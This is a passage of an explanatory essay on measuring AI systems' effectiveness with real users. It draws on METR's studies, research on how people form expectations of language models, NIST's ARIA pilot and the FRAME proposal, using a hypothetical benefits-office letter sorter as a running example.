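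Time savings estimated from records of the work can also be too high. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code, a programming agent, sped up seven of METR's technical staff by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for. The report calls this a soft upper limit on their real gain, because people give the agent tasks that suit it.

### From a few answers to a general impression

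People often form their expectations of a language model from a handful of its answers. Someone who sees it solve a hard tax problem may assume that it can also add up a column of figures, because a person who could solve the problem could do the sum. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people judging, from a model's success or failure on one question, how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways that software could learn to predict. But where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led them to trust it on questions it got wrong.

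Later tests had similar results. In Humanity's First Exam, a right answer to one question was weak evidence of a right answer to a closely related one. Peh and colleagues describe earlier observations that non-experts drew general conclusions about prompts from single examples and struggled to recover from wrong answers. They also cite ChatBench, a 2025 study in which a model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict the accuracy of people working with it. A 2026 study they cite found that working well with AI is a separate ability from working well alone.

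The benefits office could run its own small test by showing each clerk ten of the sorter's results, asking them to predict whether it will sort each of the next 20 letters correctly, and comparing their predictions with what it does. If the clerks expect it to succeed as often on handwriting as on print, they need to know about the 80% figure before they start using it.

### Four combinations

A system can be effective or not, and its users can feel that it meets their expectations or that it doesn't.

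| | Users feel it meets expectations | Users feel it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Clerks hoped for fewer stray letters than when they sorted by hand, and get them | The vendor promised 99%, and the clerks distrust a sorter that gets 96.3% and still beats sorting by hand |
| Ineffective | Developers in METR's first trial felt faster but took longer | Alibaba's best agents got lower ratings with the assistant and liked it less than the weakest agents did |

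An ineffective system with contented users is the hardest case to correct, because nobody complains. Only a measurement that doesn't depend on the users' impressions will detect it. Disappointed users can make an effective system less effective. If distrust leads the clerks to overrule 5% of right suggestions instead of 2%, success falls from 95.5% to 92.6%. The office should then correct the promises made about the system before it buys a better model.

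### Do expectations belong in the definition?

Because expectations can change results in this way, one could argue that they belong in the definition of effectiveness. Another argument for including them is that people choose a system for what its provider says it will do, so a system that does less has failed them even if it is better than nothing.

Including expectations would have strange consequences, however. A vendor could make its sorter more effective by promising less, without changing the software. If two offices had identical post, staff and results, but one manager had expected more, their systems would differ in effectiveness. The tool in METR's first trial would have been fairly effective, because developers felt it sped them up almost as much as they had predicted, and the evaluation would have missed that it slowed them down.

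It is therefore better to treat satisfaction as a separate component of usability, as ISO does. The definition doesn't need to single out the effect of expectations on results, because a success rate measured with real users already includes it. The broken promise matters too, but it concerns the provider's claim, and the office can record it as a missed requirement. Satisfaction does count as effectiveness when it is the goal, as with a story generator, which fails if it bores its readers even when its grammar is correct.

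### NIST's pilot with three kinds of test

Evaluators have started to build methods that collect results and impressions together. NIST (2025) describes a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which tested applications based on generative AI in three ways. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose until they felt they had what they needed.

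The three tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. One application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, a stand-in for protecting private information. Another planned meals around dietary restrictions, and a third planned trips. Trained annotators judged the 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated, for example, how accurate and satisfying the information was, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to use it again or take the trip it recommended.

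NIST combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that an application's output doesn't meet the needs of its intended use.

| Example | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing different applications, since each did a different task, but scores within a row can be compared. The television guide scored worse with ordinary users than with fixed prompts, and the meal planner scored much better. There were only three fixed prompts for the television guide and eight for the meal planner, so they may have been unusually easy or hard. In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three scores, which is cautious but hides the other two.

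Users and annotators also rated risk differently in the field tests. Users' answers gave a lower risk than the annotators' labels for the trip planner (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal planner (2.03 against 3.56). A traveller can easily be pleased with a plan that contains a wrong bus route. For the television guide, users' answers gave the higher risk. Annotating such conversations is difficult. In the first round of judgements on whether an application had broken a rule, annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 times.

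### The FRAME proposal

In *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), Schwartz and Waters, who both worked on the plan for ARIA, propose doing this on a much larger scale. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would have thousands of people carry out realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems. Participants would report what they did with the output, including when they reworked it, ignored it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks, so that evaluators could compare how a system performs under ideal conditions with how it performs when people use it.

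FRAME calls this part the testing sandbox. A second part, the metrics hub, would turn the records into regular indicators for people who decide whether to use a system. These indicators would cover how much people use the system, how much rework it causes, how well it serves different groups, signs of harm, value to the organisation, and longer-term effects on society. The central idea is to measure differences between users, which benchmarks usually remove as noise.

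Sharing the infrastructure makes sense, because few organisations the size of the benefits office could afford their own panel. But the proposal has no results yet, and stand-in tasks in a sandbox still differ from the daily work of a post room. The proposal also relies heavily on participants' reports, and METR's first trial shows how wrong such reports can be about time saved. To find out whether a tool saves time, which is one of its aims, FRAME would need logged times and a group working without AI. The description of the sandbox includes logs but no such group.

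### What field evaluation costs

The case for testing with real users is strong when the result depends on how a person uses the system's output. In the Oxford study, a health service could not have predicted what happened with real people from either the exam questions or the simulated patients. The objections are that such tests are expensive and slow and that their results are hard to compare, but these objections are stronger in some cases than in others.

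The cost of a trial depends mostly on whose time it needs. In METR's first trial, 16 developers worked roughly 490 hours in total, which came to about $74,000 at $150 an hour. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or less than £3,000 for all 1,298. Neither figure includes the researchers' time. A company about to release a health chatbot to the public should be able to afford a trial like Oxford's.

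Delays are harder to avoid when the outcome takes time. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. That delay is tolerable for a screening system that stays the same, but developers replace language models much sooner. The Oxford study appeared 16 months after its last conversation. Its explanation of where conversations go wrong will probably stay useful longer than its percentages, because evaluators can check a new model for the same problems.

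Field trials also rarely test the same use of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three trials of AI in breast screening. In Sweden's large trial, AI determined how many radiologists read each image. In the second, it replaced one of two radiologists, and in the third, it helped a radiologist who worked alone. The number of cancers found rose by 29%, 4% and 14%, respectively. The combined estimate is a 13% rise, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise, and the review advises against using this estimate. A hospital should look for the trial closest to its own way of working.

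The question that justifies a proper trial at the benefits office is whether clerks do better with the sorter than without it. If their true accuracy is 95.5% with it and 94.5% without it, the office needs about 7,500 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a month and a half of post, and judging all 15,000 letters by hand would take 125 hours. The office should assign letters to the two groups at random, so that the difficult ones don't end up concentrated in one group. Before the trial, it should ask the clerks what they expect and get the vendor to agree not to change the model until the trial is over.
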